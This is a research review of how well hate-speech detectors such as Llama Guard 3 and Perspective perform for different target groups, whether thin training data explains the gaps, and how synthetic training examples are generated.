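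Native speakers then reviewed the errors and found that slang was a common cause. In Tamil, the number nine is a coded word for trans people. GPT-3.5 translated a comment asking a man whether he was trans as a compliment rating him nine out of ten, then classified it as harmless. It also translated a southern Italian slur for gay men as "rich man". Training GPT-3.5 on labelled posts raised F1 in every language. The gain was larger on the original posts than on translations in Italian and English-Tamil, but slightly smaller in Chinese.

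GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models probably know more slang. Chan and colleagues used a single label for homophobia and transphobia, so their scores don't show how well the model detected transphobia alone. The example of the number nine still matters, because a detector can't detect an insult that the translator has removed.

### Llama Guard 3 and the HateBench studies

Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, does much better than the detectors of 2020, at least on machine-written text. Zhang and colleagues tested it on HateBenchSet. The table adds the share of hateful texts in each category, calculated from their counts for each subgroup.

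| Category | Texts | Hateful | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1,663 | 54% | 85.1 | 94.7 | 89.6 |
| Origin | 1,157 | 50% | 82.7 | 93.4 | 87.8 |
| Disability | 1,167 | 43% | 81.2 | 89.4 | 85.1 |
| Gender | 1,362 | 46% | 77.3 | 92.4 | 84.2 |
| Race | 1,578 | 43% | 79.5 | 87.7 | 83.4 |
| Sexuality | 911 | 38% | 73.0 | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| All | 7,838 | 46% | 80.6 | 91.1 | 85.5 |

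Some of the F1 gap comes from the mix of hateful and harmless texts in each category. A category with more harmless texts gives a detector more chances to wrongly flag one, which lowers precision. Recall doesn't depend on the mix, but Llama Guard 3's recall still differs by 12 points between religion and sexuality. The model misses about one in seven hateful texts about religion and more than one in four about sexuality.

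Thin coverage in the older datasets doesn't predict this ranking well. Disability, which few datasets cover, scores almost exactly the overall average. Among subgroups, Christians score highest, at 92.8, and straight people lowest, at 63.5. Men (73.8), Native Americans (79.1) and Asian people (80.2) also score low. Each subgroup has only about 100 hateful texts, so a difference of a few points means little, but chance can't explain the 29-point gap between the highest and lowest. Straight people and men may score low because dataset builders disagree about whether abuse of a dominant group is hate speech. If Llama Guard 3 uses a narrower definition than HateBenchSet's labellers, some of its "errors" reflect that difference.

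How the groups rank also depends on whether people or machines wrote the texts. Shen and colleagues scored Perspective on machine-written texts and on human comments from Measuring Hate Speech. On the human comments, its F1 was 0.85 for bisexual people, 0.84 for lesbians, 0.80 for gay people and 0.76 for straight people. On the machine-written texts, straight people went from last to first among these four groups, at 0.83, followed by bisexual people at 0.75, lesbians at 0.68 and gay people at 0.67. Migrant workers had the lowest score on the human comments, at 0.62.

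Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study and added text from three newer models. Overall detector scores on the original texts were close to the first study's, with Perspective's F1 at 0.819 instead of 0.821. Scores by group were also similar, except those for gay people. The new texts show little about hate written by the latest models, because OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and current version of GPT-4 produced no hateful text. Most of the hateful texts came from the older open models and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

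The repeat study also tested a newer detector, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Becker and colleagues couldn't label 16,524 texts by hand, so they used the model as a judge and checked it against the human labels in the original HateBenchSet. Its hate F1 was 0.865 overall, about the same as the best detector in the first study. Its score was highest for Christians (0.959) and lowest for non-binary people (0.771), Black people (0.761) and Asian people (0.754). When it disagreed with the human labellers, it had usually labelled a harmless text as hateful.

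### Transgender and non-binary people

Zhang and colleagues give no Llama Guard 3 score for transgender people, but their other figures allow an estimate. A category's F1 is the average of its subgroups' F1 scores, each weighted by the subgroup's number of hateful texts plus the number of its texts that the detector flags. Nearly a quarter of the hateful texts about gender target men, and Llama Guard 3 scores 73.8 on that subgroup, compared with 84.2 on the whole category. Its scores on the other five subgroups (women, non-binary people, transgender women, transgender men and transgender people in general) must therefore average about 87.

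One of the five could still be well below that, but Zhang and colleagues don't list any of them among the weak subgroups. They also picked out twelve groups on which Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small general-purpose model, did poorly without training. None of the twelve is a transgender group. The two lowest F1 scores were for physical disability, at 9.8, and cognitive disability, at 17.6.

On this test, Llama Guard 3 probably catches attacks on transgender people about as well as attacks on most groups. HateBenchSet has about 295 hateful texts about transgender people, enough to measure a detector's recall on them to within roughly five percentage points.

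Good results on synthetic text may not carry over to real posts. Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 85.5 on HateBenchSet to 56.2 on the human comments in Measuring Hate Speech. HateBenchSet was generated from simple prompts that name the group outright, whereas people who attack trans people online often don't name them. A classifier that does well on "transgender women are" followed by an insult may do much worse on a sneering comment about bathrooms.

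Detectors seem to have more trouble with texts about non-binary people. GPT-5-mini's low score suggests this, and the votes of the six automated judges that Zhang and colleagues used to label their own synthetic texts also hint at it. Two or three of the six judges voted "hateful" on 14.9% of the texts about non-binary people, compared with 11.1% of all texts and between 11.1% and 12.6% of the texts about each of the three transgender subgroups. These split votes show that the judges disagreed more often about texts on non-binary people, but not which judges were wrong.

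### Older people

HateBenchSet has no texts about older people. Zhang and colleagues also left age out of their own dataset because they considered hate against an age group hard to define, but they tested detectors on New-Wave Hate, a collection of posts about six newer kinds of hatred, including ageism and hatred of Asian people. All six commercial systems did at least 23 points worse on ageism.

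| System | Anti-Asian hate | Ageism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 52.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 65.9 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.9 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.3 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 82.8 | 10.4 |

Zhang and colleagues report these as F1 scores, but they also report that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of the ageist posts. At 3% recall, the F1 score for detecting hate can't exceed about 6 out of 100. Either one of the two figures is wrong, or the F1 scores also average in results on harmless posts, in which case the systems did even worse on the ageist posts than the table suggests.

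Gemini returned a valid answer for almost every post, so refusals don't explain the misses, but the instructions might. The definition of hate speech that Zhang and colleagues gave their automated judges lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and origin, but not age. If they used the same wording for this test, the general-purpose models were partly following their instructions. Either way, a platform that copied that definition would give older people very little protection.

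### Seven systems and the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems on the same sentences. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, usually, a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. The systems were Perspective, OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation tools, and four general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Scores ran from 0 to 1, though Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs.

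Averaged over the seven systems, sentences attacking people for their sexual orientation scored 0.82, compared with 0.79 for race, 0.77 for gender, 0.74 for religion, 0.72 for disability, 0.60 for age and 0.58 for class. The categories mix neutral names with slurs, and having more slurs raises a category's score, so the averages are only a rough guide to how strongly the systems respond to each kind of hatred. However, the low score for age fits the results on ageist posts.

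The systems disagreed a lot about individual groups. Mistral's moderation tool gave attacks on Asian people an average score of 0.999, while Perspective gave them 0.627. For attacks on Christians, average scores ranged from 0.588 to 0.970. The standard deviation of the scores was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores varied more for age and disability than for sexual orientation, gender or race, so the protection of older and disabled people depends more on which system a platform uses.

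Some of this disagreement would disappear in practice, because the systems use different scales. Fasching and Lelkes calculated that OpenAI's tool flags a sentence above a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629. The four general-purpose models had no fixed threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, could give two sentences the same score and flag only one, depending on the group. All four models now have successors, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on the newer versions.

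### When the group's name sets off the detector

All these tests also contain harmless texts, and a detector can fail a group by flagging those as hateful because they mention it. This identity-term bias starts in training. If most of the training posts that contain "gay" are attacks, the detector learns to raise its score whenever the word appears. That works well on test posts collected in the same way, but badly on ordinary traffic, where most people who write "gay" are talking about themselves, their friends or the news.

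HateCheck tests whether detectors wrongly flag harmless statements about groups, such as "I live with two" followed by the name of a group. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets flagged 79% of these neutral statements and 78% of positive ones such as "I love" plus the group's name. The model trained on the Founta tweets flagged 41% and 47%. Perspective flagged 16% of the neutral statements but 46% of the positive ones. In the multilingual tests, the model wrongly flagged 60% of positive statements in Hindi and 19% in Italian.

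Shen and colleagues measured which words most influence a detector's decisions by replacing each word in 1,000 texts with a placeholder, one at a time, and recording how far the score moved. "Gay" was the most influential word for all three detectors they examined (Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool and TweetHate), ahead of "inferior" and "disgusting". Each detector's fifteen most influential words also included words for lesbians, white people and Asian people, but none for transgender people, although around 90 of the texts should have been about transgender people.

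A high place on this list doesn't prove bias, since a sentence usually has to name a group to be hate speech. But it shows how much a detector's output depends on one word, and it suggests that these detectors react less strongly to "transgender" than to "gay". That would mean fewer false flags for trans people and possibly more missed attacks on them.

Swearing makes false flags more likely. Shen and colleagues found that 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts about identity groups contained profanity, often used for emphatic praise, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly judged 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 46.3% of GPT-4's, and flagged the rest.

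Becker and colleagues found the most lopsided result for gay people. In their repetition, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. One of the harmless texts said that gay people are awesome and that the writer was glad to be gay. Every other detector had the same problem except the one trained on HateXplain.

This result needs some caution. The 595 flagged texts outnumber the 486 that Becker and colleagues generated for each group, so the count must include texts from another of their test sets, perhaps the human comments. The problem also disappeared when they reran the analysis on the first study's results, and they blame the thresholds, which they had chosen to maximise each detector's F1. That explanation is plausible, and it is rather worrying because this is a common way to choose thresholds. With these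 thresholds, Perspective's overall F1 on the original texts was almost unchanged, even though most of its flags on posts about gay people were wrong.

Newer systems do better on simple cases. Fasching and Lelkes also wrote positive sentences about each group. For those without slurs, five of the seven systems gave average scores below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's moderation tool averaged about 0.1. Some of the highest scores from these two were for praise of white nationalists, which many people would want a system to detect.

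### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves, as a joke or a mark of belonging. HateCheck has 81 such cases, and the four detectors of 2020–21 got between 19% and 40% of them right. They did worst on two forms of a slur for gay men, where only two of their 128 verdicts (32 cases for each detector) were correct. Results for other words varied by detector. The Davidson model accepted 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of a slur for Black people, while the other three flagged every one. All four accepted between 73% and 100% of the reclaimed uses of a common sexist insult.

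Fasching and Lelkes wrote friendly sentences that call a group great people but name it with a slur, and the seven systems they tested disagreed about them. For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave hate-speech scores from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 0.018 to 0.142. Friendly sentences with a homophobic slur averaged 0.519 across all seven systems.

Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as hidden hate speech, whereas Röttger and colleagues treat reclaimed slurs as harmless. Both can be right, because whether a slur is hateful depends on who is speaking. A gay man who praises his friends with a slur means something different from a stranger who uses it about them. A detector that reads only the sentence can't tell the two apart, so the platform has to choose between flagging some harmless uses and missing some hateful ones.

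### What false flags cost

False flags matter more on a real platform than in these tests, because most real posts are harmless. On HateBenchSet's texts about sexuality, Llama Guard 3's recall and precision imply that it wrongly flags about 8% of the harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 real posts mentioning gay, lesbian, bisexual or straight people were hateful, the classifier would, at those rates, catch 73 of them and flag about 820 harmless posts, so eleven of every twelve flagged posts would be harmless. The rate of false flags on real posts may well be lower, since HateBenchSet's harmless texts include a lot of swearing. But even a 1% rate would produce 99 false flags, more than the 73 hateful posts caught.

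The effect of wrong flags depends on how the platform handles them. If moderators review every flag, they spend most of their time on harmless posts and take longer to reach real attacks. If the platform hides flagged posts automatically, the people most affected are those who mention the group most often, many of whom are its members. Röttger and colleagues point out that a detector that flags reclaimed slurs penalises the communities that hate speech usually targets.

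Detectors can also wrongly flag people who answer hate speech. Staff at anti-hate organisations told Röttger and colleagues that moderation systems catch people who quote an attack to condemn it, and the HateCheck results supported them. Perspective flagged 84% of the cases that quoted hate to denounce it and 82% of those that denounced it without a direct quotation. The SiftNinja detector flagged only about 20% of either kind, but it also missed nearly all of the hate speech itself.

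## How much of the gap comes from missing examples?

Detectors do badly on some groups partly because their training data held too few posts about them. Detectors transfer poorly to groups they have never seen, and adding examples about a group can help. But detectors do better on some groups with few examples than on others with many, and I know of no study that cleanly separates the effect of coverage from that of other differences between groups.

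### Training on one group and testing on another

For *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University pooled four English datasets, including HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, and built ten smaller corpora from them. Each corpus was 30% hateful posts against one group and 70% harmless posts. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on each corpus, tested it on all ten, and averaged the results over five runs.

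When a detector was trained and tested on the same group, its hate F1 was above 70 for seven of the ten groups. When the groups differed, it was below 40 in 70 of the 90 pairings. The detector trained on hate against Jews scored 79.9 when tested on the same group and 14.3 when tested on women. A program that flagged every post would have scored about 46, and only ten of the 90 mismatched pairings scored higher.

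Detectors usually transferred better between groups in the same category. The one trained on hate against women scored 58.6 on hate against men and 57.3 on hate against LGBTQ+ people, its best results outside its own group. The researchers then repeated the test with whole categories.

| Trained on | Tested on race | Tested on religion | Tested on gender and sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 76.6 | 73.7 | 41.8 |
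| Religion | 56.3 | 78.5 | 30.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 48.1 | 48.4 | 70.9 |

Race and religion transfer to each other partly because people attack Jews on both grounds and often treat Muslims and Arabs as one group. The researchers put posts that fitted two categories into both corpora. The table suggests that, for transgender people, a dataset of racist and anti-Muslim posts is a poor substitute for posts about gender and sexuality, however large it is.

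Training on one group alone is an extreme case, since most detectors learn from posts about many groups. In *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024) came closer to normal practice by training detectors on Measuring Hate Speech comments about five categories and testing them on comments about two others, age and disability. Their method, which tries to remove information about the target before the detector decides, reached an F1 of 0.73, and five earlier methods ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. So a detector can do tolerably well on categories it has never seen. But Chen and colleagues didn't train a version with the age and disability comments included, so their results don't show how much the missing examples affected performance.

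Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, come closer to an estimate. They trained three simple classifiers on tweets in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women were the subject of a negative verb. When they tested the classifiers on a second set of tweets, with no restriction on groups or grammar, F1 fell by 15 to 21 points. Within that second set, the classifiers scored 2 to 8 points lower on hate against new groups than on hate against the original four. Most of the drop therefore came from how the researchers had collected the tweets, and it shrank a lot when they added some of the second set to the training data. Larger language models might behave differently, but the researchers avoided them because they might already have been trained on the test tweets.

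Negretti and Raimundo (2024), in *Evaluating Hate Speech Detection to Unseen Target Groups*, studied hate against Slavic people during the war in Ukraine. They hid the grammatical subject of each sentence and checked whether a detector's classification changed. It changed for about 7% of their tweets, but for about a third of machine-written statements about Latinos or people with mental disorders. They suggest that the detector has learned little about Slavic people, so words for them rarely lead it to classify a sentence as hate.

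This is weak evidence. Nobody labelled the tweets by hand, so the study can't show whether the detector missed more hate against Slavic people. The subject of a tweet about the war may also be a politician or the writer instead of a group. The paper is short and preliminary, and its text and table give different directions for the change in verdicts on Latinos.

### Rare groups that score well

Coverage doesn't explain the whole gap. In 2025, Casula and Tonelli trained a detector on 1,000 random posts from Measuring Hate Speech for *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, and its scores don't rise and fall with the number of examples in each category. The table gives its hate F1 by category, before any augmentation, next to its scores on the matching HateCheck groups.

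| Category | Measuring Hate Speech | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.76 | Gay people 0.25 |
| Disability | 0.70 | Disabled people 0.11 |
| Race | 0.70 | Black people 0.22 |
| Gender | 0.64 | Women 0.14, trans people 0.10 |
| Age | 0.55 | Not included |
| Origin | 0.50 | Immigrants 0.11 |
| Religion | 0.49 | Muslims 0.15 |

Disability is rare in the corpus, but it scores the same as race and higher than gender, the two largest categories. Age, the rarest category, does score low, as we would expect if missing examples caused the gap. The scores are averages of five runs. Religion has the lowest, but that ranking is uncertain because its score varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.12, against 0.02 to 0.05 for the others).

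*Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern with finer groups. It reports accuracy on 15 groups for a BERT model trained on Learning from the Worst, a dataset that people wrote to fool a detector. The model reached 83% on disabled people with 374 training examples and 86% on South Asian people with 274, but only 75% on transgender people with 640 and 73% on women with 1,652. The two worst results, 43% for gay men and 41% for Black women, did come from groups with few examples. Across all 15 groups, the rank correlation between examples and accuracy works out at about 0.36, which could easily be chance with so few groups.

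In a more direct test, Shah and colleagues trained the detector with increasing numbers of examples about Black people, and its performance on that group improved. They conclude that training data is important but not the only factor. That seems right, though they show this result for only one group, which already had plenty of examples.

The evidence from real tweets is also mixed. Tonneau and colleagues compared 12 languages and countries and found that detection was better where the targets in academic datasets more closely matched the targets of actual hate (a correlation of 0.76). Detection did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data. This suggests that the mix of targets matters more than the number of posts, but 12 is a small sample and countries differ in many other ways. Hate based on politics, which few datasets cover, was over-represented among the hate that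 detectors missed in ten of the 12 samples, but hate based on gender was also over-represented in seven, even though many datasets cover it.

Eight open general-purpose models, which need no hate-speech dataset, also performed unevenly across groups in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026). They were best at separating hateful from harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people, with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. They were worst on women (0.57) and Black people (0.58), two of the best-covered groups in the field. Gaps in hate-speech datasets can't directly explain that ranking.

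### What else makes a group hard to detect

Casula and Tonelli suggest that the breadth of a category matters. Origin covers people from anywhere, and religion covers every faith, each of which attracts its own kind of attack. The cross-group experiment supports this, since the detector trained on hate against Jews scored only 25.5 on posts about Muslims. But breadth is partly a coverage problem, because a category can have many posts overall and still have too few about one faith.

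Hate against some groups also relies heavily on a few words, which I suspect is why the detector scores so well on disability. If most of the hateful comments about disabled people in Measuring Hate Speech contain the r-word or a handful of similar insults, a detector needs only a few examples to learn them. No source states this, but the table above fits it. HateCheck mostly uses neutral names for groups, and the detector's score fell from 0.70 on real comments about disability to 0.11 on HateCheck's cases about disabled people, the largest drop for any category. If so, the high score shows that the detector learned the insults, but is little evidence of how well it protects disabled people from attacks that don't use them.

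Shah and colleagues measured how many of the most frequent words in posts against one group also appear often in posts against the others. The overlap was 0.79 for Black people and 0.15 for Hispanic people, for whom the detector scored only 60%. But the detector did well for South Asian and Arab people despite low overlap, so vocabulary doesn't explain the whole gap either.

Coded or mild hate is even harder to detect, whatever the group. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, scored machine-written test posts by how warm or cold they were towards a group and how competent they made it seem. The further a cluster of posts lay from neutral, the more accurate Perspective was. Detectors will therefore be less accurate for groups whose attackers prefer insinuation to open contempt, even with the same number of examples. Training on openly abusive posts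 about a group may do little to help a detector recognise insinuation.

Finally, naming a group can lower a detector's score. Jin and colleagues put seven group names into the same 333 sentences and ran them through five models. All five tended to give higher hate scores when the sentence named gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower ones when it named women or disabled people. Jin and colleagues then subtracted each group's average bias from its scores on a separate test set. This raised Perspective's recall from 55% to 75% for disabled people and from 62% to 78% for women, with little loss of precision and no new training examples. The correction did almost nothing for Llama Guard 3, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1.

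This doesn't rule out missing data as a cause, because the names may have scored low for lack of examples. Jin and colleagues suspect this happened with ToxDect, an academic detector that caught 97% of the hate against Muslims but 35% against trans people and 23% against disabled people. They couldn't check, because its training dataset doesn't record which group each example targets.

### Men, straight people and what counts as hate

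Llama Guard 3's low scores on attacks against men and straight people may come from a narrower definition of hate speech, but its training data may also have included too few such attacks. More examples would fix a shortage, but they would resolve a difference in definition only if the developer agreed with the new labels.

There is some evidence that missing examples contribute to the gap for men. In the cross-group experiment, the detector trained on 1,832 posts about men scored 47.2 on men, while the one trained on 27,960 posts about women scored 58.6 on the same test. However, the detector trained on only 2,328 posts about white people scored 70.6 on that group. That score may be too high, because the researchers duplicated some posts in the small corpora. If they did so before splitting off the test posts, the same post could appear in both training and testing.

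There is also evidence of disagreement. The people who labelled Measuring Hate Speech rated attacks on dominant groups as less severe on average than attacks on marginalised ones. If such labels were mostly noise, removing hate against dominant groups from the training data should improve detectors. The Carnegie Mellon researchers tried this on seven datasets, and performance improved significantly on two, the same number as when they removed hate against other groups of similar size. Attacks on men, white people and Christians therefore don't seem to confuse detectors much. I lean towards missing data as the larger problem for men. The question is open for straight people, who were not among the ten groups.

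Disagreement over definitions can affect marginalised groups too. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models on the same 421 HateCheck templates, changing only the group named. All four did very well overall, but one missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. The first model's explanations show that its definition shifted with the group. In 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women, it described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, yet called the same sentence group hatred when it named another group. These explanations may not give the model's real reasons, but its verdicts changed as well.

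Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women remained, and one model missed more hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention. Women are among the best-covered groups, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain this gap.

### Do short tests exaggerate the gaps?

Missing examples explain some of the gaps between groups, depending on the type of error. HateCheck includes cases on reclaimed slurs, and on words that merely look like slurs, for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared groups on identical sentences, most of the differences in false flags disappeared, because they had come from the reclaimed slurs. The gap in missed hate against women remained in the same comparison, so uneven test content didn't cause it.

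Template tests can still mislead about the size of the gap between groups. They repeat a small stock of phrases, so a detector's odd response to one phrase counts many times. They also use neutral names where real attackers often use slurs. Casula and Tonelli caution that their own detector scored so low on HateCheck for every group that the differences between groups are weak evidence of how it would treat real comments. On GPT-HateCheck, which has more natural machine-written sentences, Jin and colleagues found that the larger version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.97 for trans people, 0.90 for women and 0.88 for immigrants. Those gaps are much smaller than the older detectors' and again don't match how well the datasets cover each group.

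### An experiment that would isolate coverage

To measure what missing examples cost, a researcher would vary the number of examples about one group and hold everything else fixed. Let R_b(n) be a detector's recall on group b after training on n examples about it. The gap between a well-covered group a and a thinly covered group b then splits into two parts:

R_a(n_a) − R_b(n_b) = [R_a(n_a) − R_b(n_a)] + [R_b(n_a) − R_b(n_b)]

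The first bracket is the gap that would remain if both groups had the same number of examples. The second is the recall that group b loses because it has fewer. Suppose recall is 80% for women with 1,000 examples and 60% for transgender people with 50. If recall for transgender people rises to 72% with 1,000 examples, missing examples account for 12 of the 20 points, and the other 8 come from something else.

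The training set would need to keep the same size and share of hateful posts, so each added post would replace a similar one about another group. The posts should come from one source and one team of labellers, since Parent and colleagues' results suggest that a change of source can matter more than a change of group. The researcher would also need several random draws at each step, and a comparison run that adds the same number of posts about other groups, to check that the gain doesn't come from replacing stale posts with fresh ones. Zhang and colleagues found, using synthetic posts, that training on all groups beat training on a weak group alone, so examples about other groups also matter.

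The test posts should separate new groups from new wording, as the benchmark in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) does. One of its eight tests pairs unseen targets with familiar comparisons, threats and opinions, another does the reverse, and a third makes both new. A detector that fails only the first of these lacks examples of the group, while one that fails only the second lacks examples of how people express hate.

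The simplest test would remove training examples for a group that has plenty and measure how much its recall falls, but detecting hate against women may take more or fewer examples than detecting hate against transgender people. Shah and colleagues' dataset has 640 training examples about transgender people, enough to plot much of the curve of recall against number of examples for that group, although posts written to fool a detector may be harder to learn from than ordinary ones.

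## How are synthetic examples for a missing group made?

Developers can make examples for an underrepresented group by altering existing posts or by having a language model write new ones. The simplest methods change single words without a language model, while the most elaborate send more than a million requests to several models. Every method starts from human-written material, which largely determines whether the synthetic examples can teach a detector anything new.

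### Word-level augmentation

Word-level augmentation (EDA) makes new posts through small random edits that replace words with synonyms, insert extra words, swap the positions of words or delete words. Casula and Tonelli applied these four operations to 1,000 posts from Measuring Hate Speech. Each operation produced 7,500 new posts, so each original had about 30 variants in total.

The method assumes that a small edit leaves a post's label unchanged. An insult usually stays insulting with two words out of order. The assumption is less safe for a harmless post whose meaning depends on one word. Deleting "not" from "Trans people are not a threat" reverses the meaning, but the program would still label the result harmless.

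EDA can't correct thin coverage by itself, because it multiplies every group by the same factor. Suppose five of the 1,000 posts are about older people. Making thirty variants of every post gives 150 about older people, which is still 0.5% of the total. A developer could make more variants of the rare posts, but the detector would then train on the same five remarks hundreds of times. Oversampling, which repeats posts unchanged, has the same limit.

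### Swapping one group's name for another

A program can also turn a post about one group into a post about another by replacing the group's name. This works even for a group with no posts, because the developer only has to supply its name. The method assumes that the sentence still makes sense after the swap and that its label is still correct.

Both assumptions often fail. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), which uses swaps to check whether a detector treats groups alike, gives the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use "gay" as an insult this way but not "straight", so the two sentences shouldn't automatically get the same label.

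Stereotypes are a bigger problem, because attackers use different themes against different groups. If a program replaces "Muslims" with "disabled people" in a post about terrorism, the result is an accusation that hardly anyone makes. Swapping can teach a detector that general contempt is hateful whichever group it names, but it can't supply the stereotypes people use against the missing group.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a way to screen out mismatches. A language model, GPT-2, estimates how probable a sentence x is from the probability of each word given the words before it:

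log P(x) = Σ log P(x_i | x_0, …, x_(i−1))

The program keeps a swapped sentence x′ only if the language model finds it at least as probable as the original sentence x, that is, if P(x′) ≥ P(x). A sentence about terrorism should become less probable when another group's name replaces "Muslims", so the program discards most of those swaps. This filter makes sense for testing fairness but is less useful for filling gaps, because it removes false stereotypes without adding realistic ones. It probably also works against rarely mentioned groups, since a name that is uncommon in the model's training text lowers the probability of any sentence containing it.

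Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compared four ways of swapping group terms. They started from 2,649 Dutch posts that each contained at least one of 85 terms for social groups.

| Method | New posts | Example of a bad swap |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary that matches type of group and part of speech | 20,393 | "Speak Dutch" became "speak Latina" |
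| Likelihood filter | 49,104 | "Coming out as female" became "coming out as young" |
| Language model with the list of 85 terms | 21,562 | An idiom with "black" that means to discredit someone got "white" instead |
| Language model without a list | 15,175 | Terms for education replaced the colours of a football club |

The likelihood filter kept about 22% of the roughly 222,000 possible swaps and still let through many odd or ungrammatical sentences. According to Bauer and colleagues, the language model without a list produced the most natural sentences because it usually stayed within one type of group. But it sometimes changed a sentence so much that the original label no longer fitted.

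People can do the matching instead. In *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023) used swaps to adapt English hate speech to Hindi and Vietnamese, because direct translation would have kept the American targets. They took 3,000 hateful posts from HateXplain and replaced groups, individuals, countries and hate terms with placeholders that recorded the type of word. After machine translation, a program filled the placeholders from tables that native speakers had written for each language.

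The tables limit how varied the generated examples can be. The English table lists 140 terms for target groups, the Hindi one 21 and the Vietnamese one 26. Khullar and colleagues found that the method's value depended on how carefully they matched the entries. The same is probably true within one language. A good table for transgender people, for example, would need the words their attackers use as well as the group's name.

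### Sentence templates

Templates like HateCheck's have a blank for a group's name and let a developer control exactly the label and the number of examples per group. Researchers mostly use them for testing. As training data they are repetitive, because filling one template with a thousand group names would still give only one sentence structure.

Templates also share name-swapping's problem with stereotypes. *GPT-HATECHECK* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) points out that a general template misses themes specific to a group, such as sexuality in hate against transgender people and crime in hate against immigrants. Instead of using templates, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, for 40 cases per combination of group and HateCheck test.

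Because a language model doesn't always follow instructions, Jin and colleagues checked each case with another model that predicts whether one statement follows from another. For harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, for instance, they kept a case only if the checking model detected a negation and, after a program removed it, classified the remaining sentence as hateful. The checks reduced the number of cases from 5,874 to 4,731.

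The share that passed was 91% for Black people, 77% for trans people and 74% for women. Jin and colleagues had refined their requests with Black people as the only target group before using them for every group, which may be why that group's share was highest. A developer who tunes a generator on a well-covered group may get fewer usable examples for the group that needs them.

### Paraphrasing real posts

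A language model can also rewrite a real post in different words. This assumes the model can keep the meaning, the target and the degree of hostility. It can vary sentence structure, vocabulary and tone far more than EDA can, and the result is still based on something a real person wrote, without republishing that person's exact words. Casula and Tonelli mention privacy as a possible advantage of synthetic data in general, and note that real posts disappear from platforms over time while synthetic ones are easy to share again.

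A paraphrase needs a post to start from, so a group with five posts still gets only five opinions. Paraphrasing is most useful together with another method. For example, a model can change the targeted group as it rewrites a post and adjust the rest of the sentence to fit.

### Generating from a few examples

Large language models can write new posts after reading a handful of examples, without further training. The developer chooses examples that share a label and a target group, and the model writes more like them. This method assumes that the examples make the intended label clear and that the model learned enough about the group in its original training to go beyond the examples. Unlike the methods described above, it can in principle add ideas about a group that are missing from the developer's own data.

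*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) was the first large dataset of this kind about many groups, though the model it relied on, GPT-3, is now outdated. The researchers collected harmless sentences about each group from blogs and news articles, and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave some of these to GPT-3, read the responses and added the best to the set of examples, repeating this until they had 20 to 50 sentences per group. They then used one harmless and one toxic set for each of 13 groups to generate 274,186 statements.

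Hartvigsen and colleagues generated at least 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless statements about each group, including Native Americans and people with mental or physical disabilities. About 98% of the statements contain no slurs or swearing. The researchers wanted this because hate without obvious keywords is hard to find by searching.

For 14,174 of the statements, they also had an existing detector score the text while GPT-3 was writing it. The program favoured wording that the detector would misjudge, so that the dataset would include toxic statements that look harmless and harmless ones that look toxic. This makes the examples harder to classify, but it also tailors them to that detector's weaknesses.

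ToxiGen treats LGBTQ+ people as one group, with 10,695 toxic and 11,596 harmless statements, and has no separate label for transgender people. It has no group for older people. A generator can produce any number of examples, but only for the groups the developer lists.

Newer work starts from less data. *ToxSyn-PT* (Brito, Dollis and colleagues, 2025) began with 160 handwritten Portuguese sentences, half about Black people and half about women, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones. It used these as examples to prompt GPT-4o mini for sentences about nine groups, including older people, disabled people and LGBTQIA+ people. To vary the results, the prompts specified a length and one of 26 kinds of argument, such as playing down a group's problems or acknowledging them. This produced 10,790 sentences.

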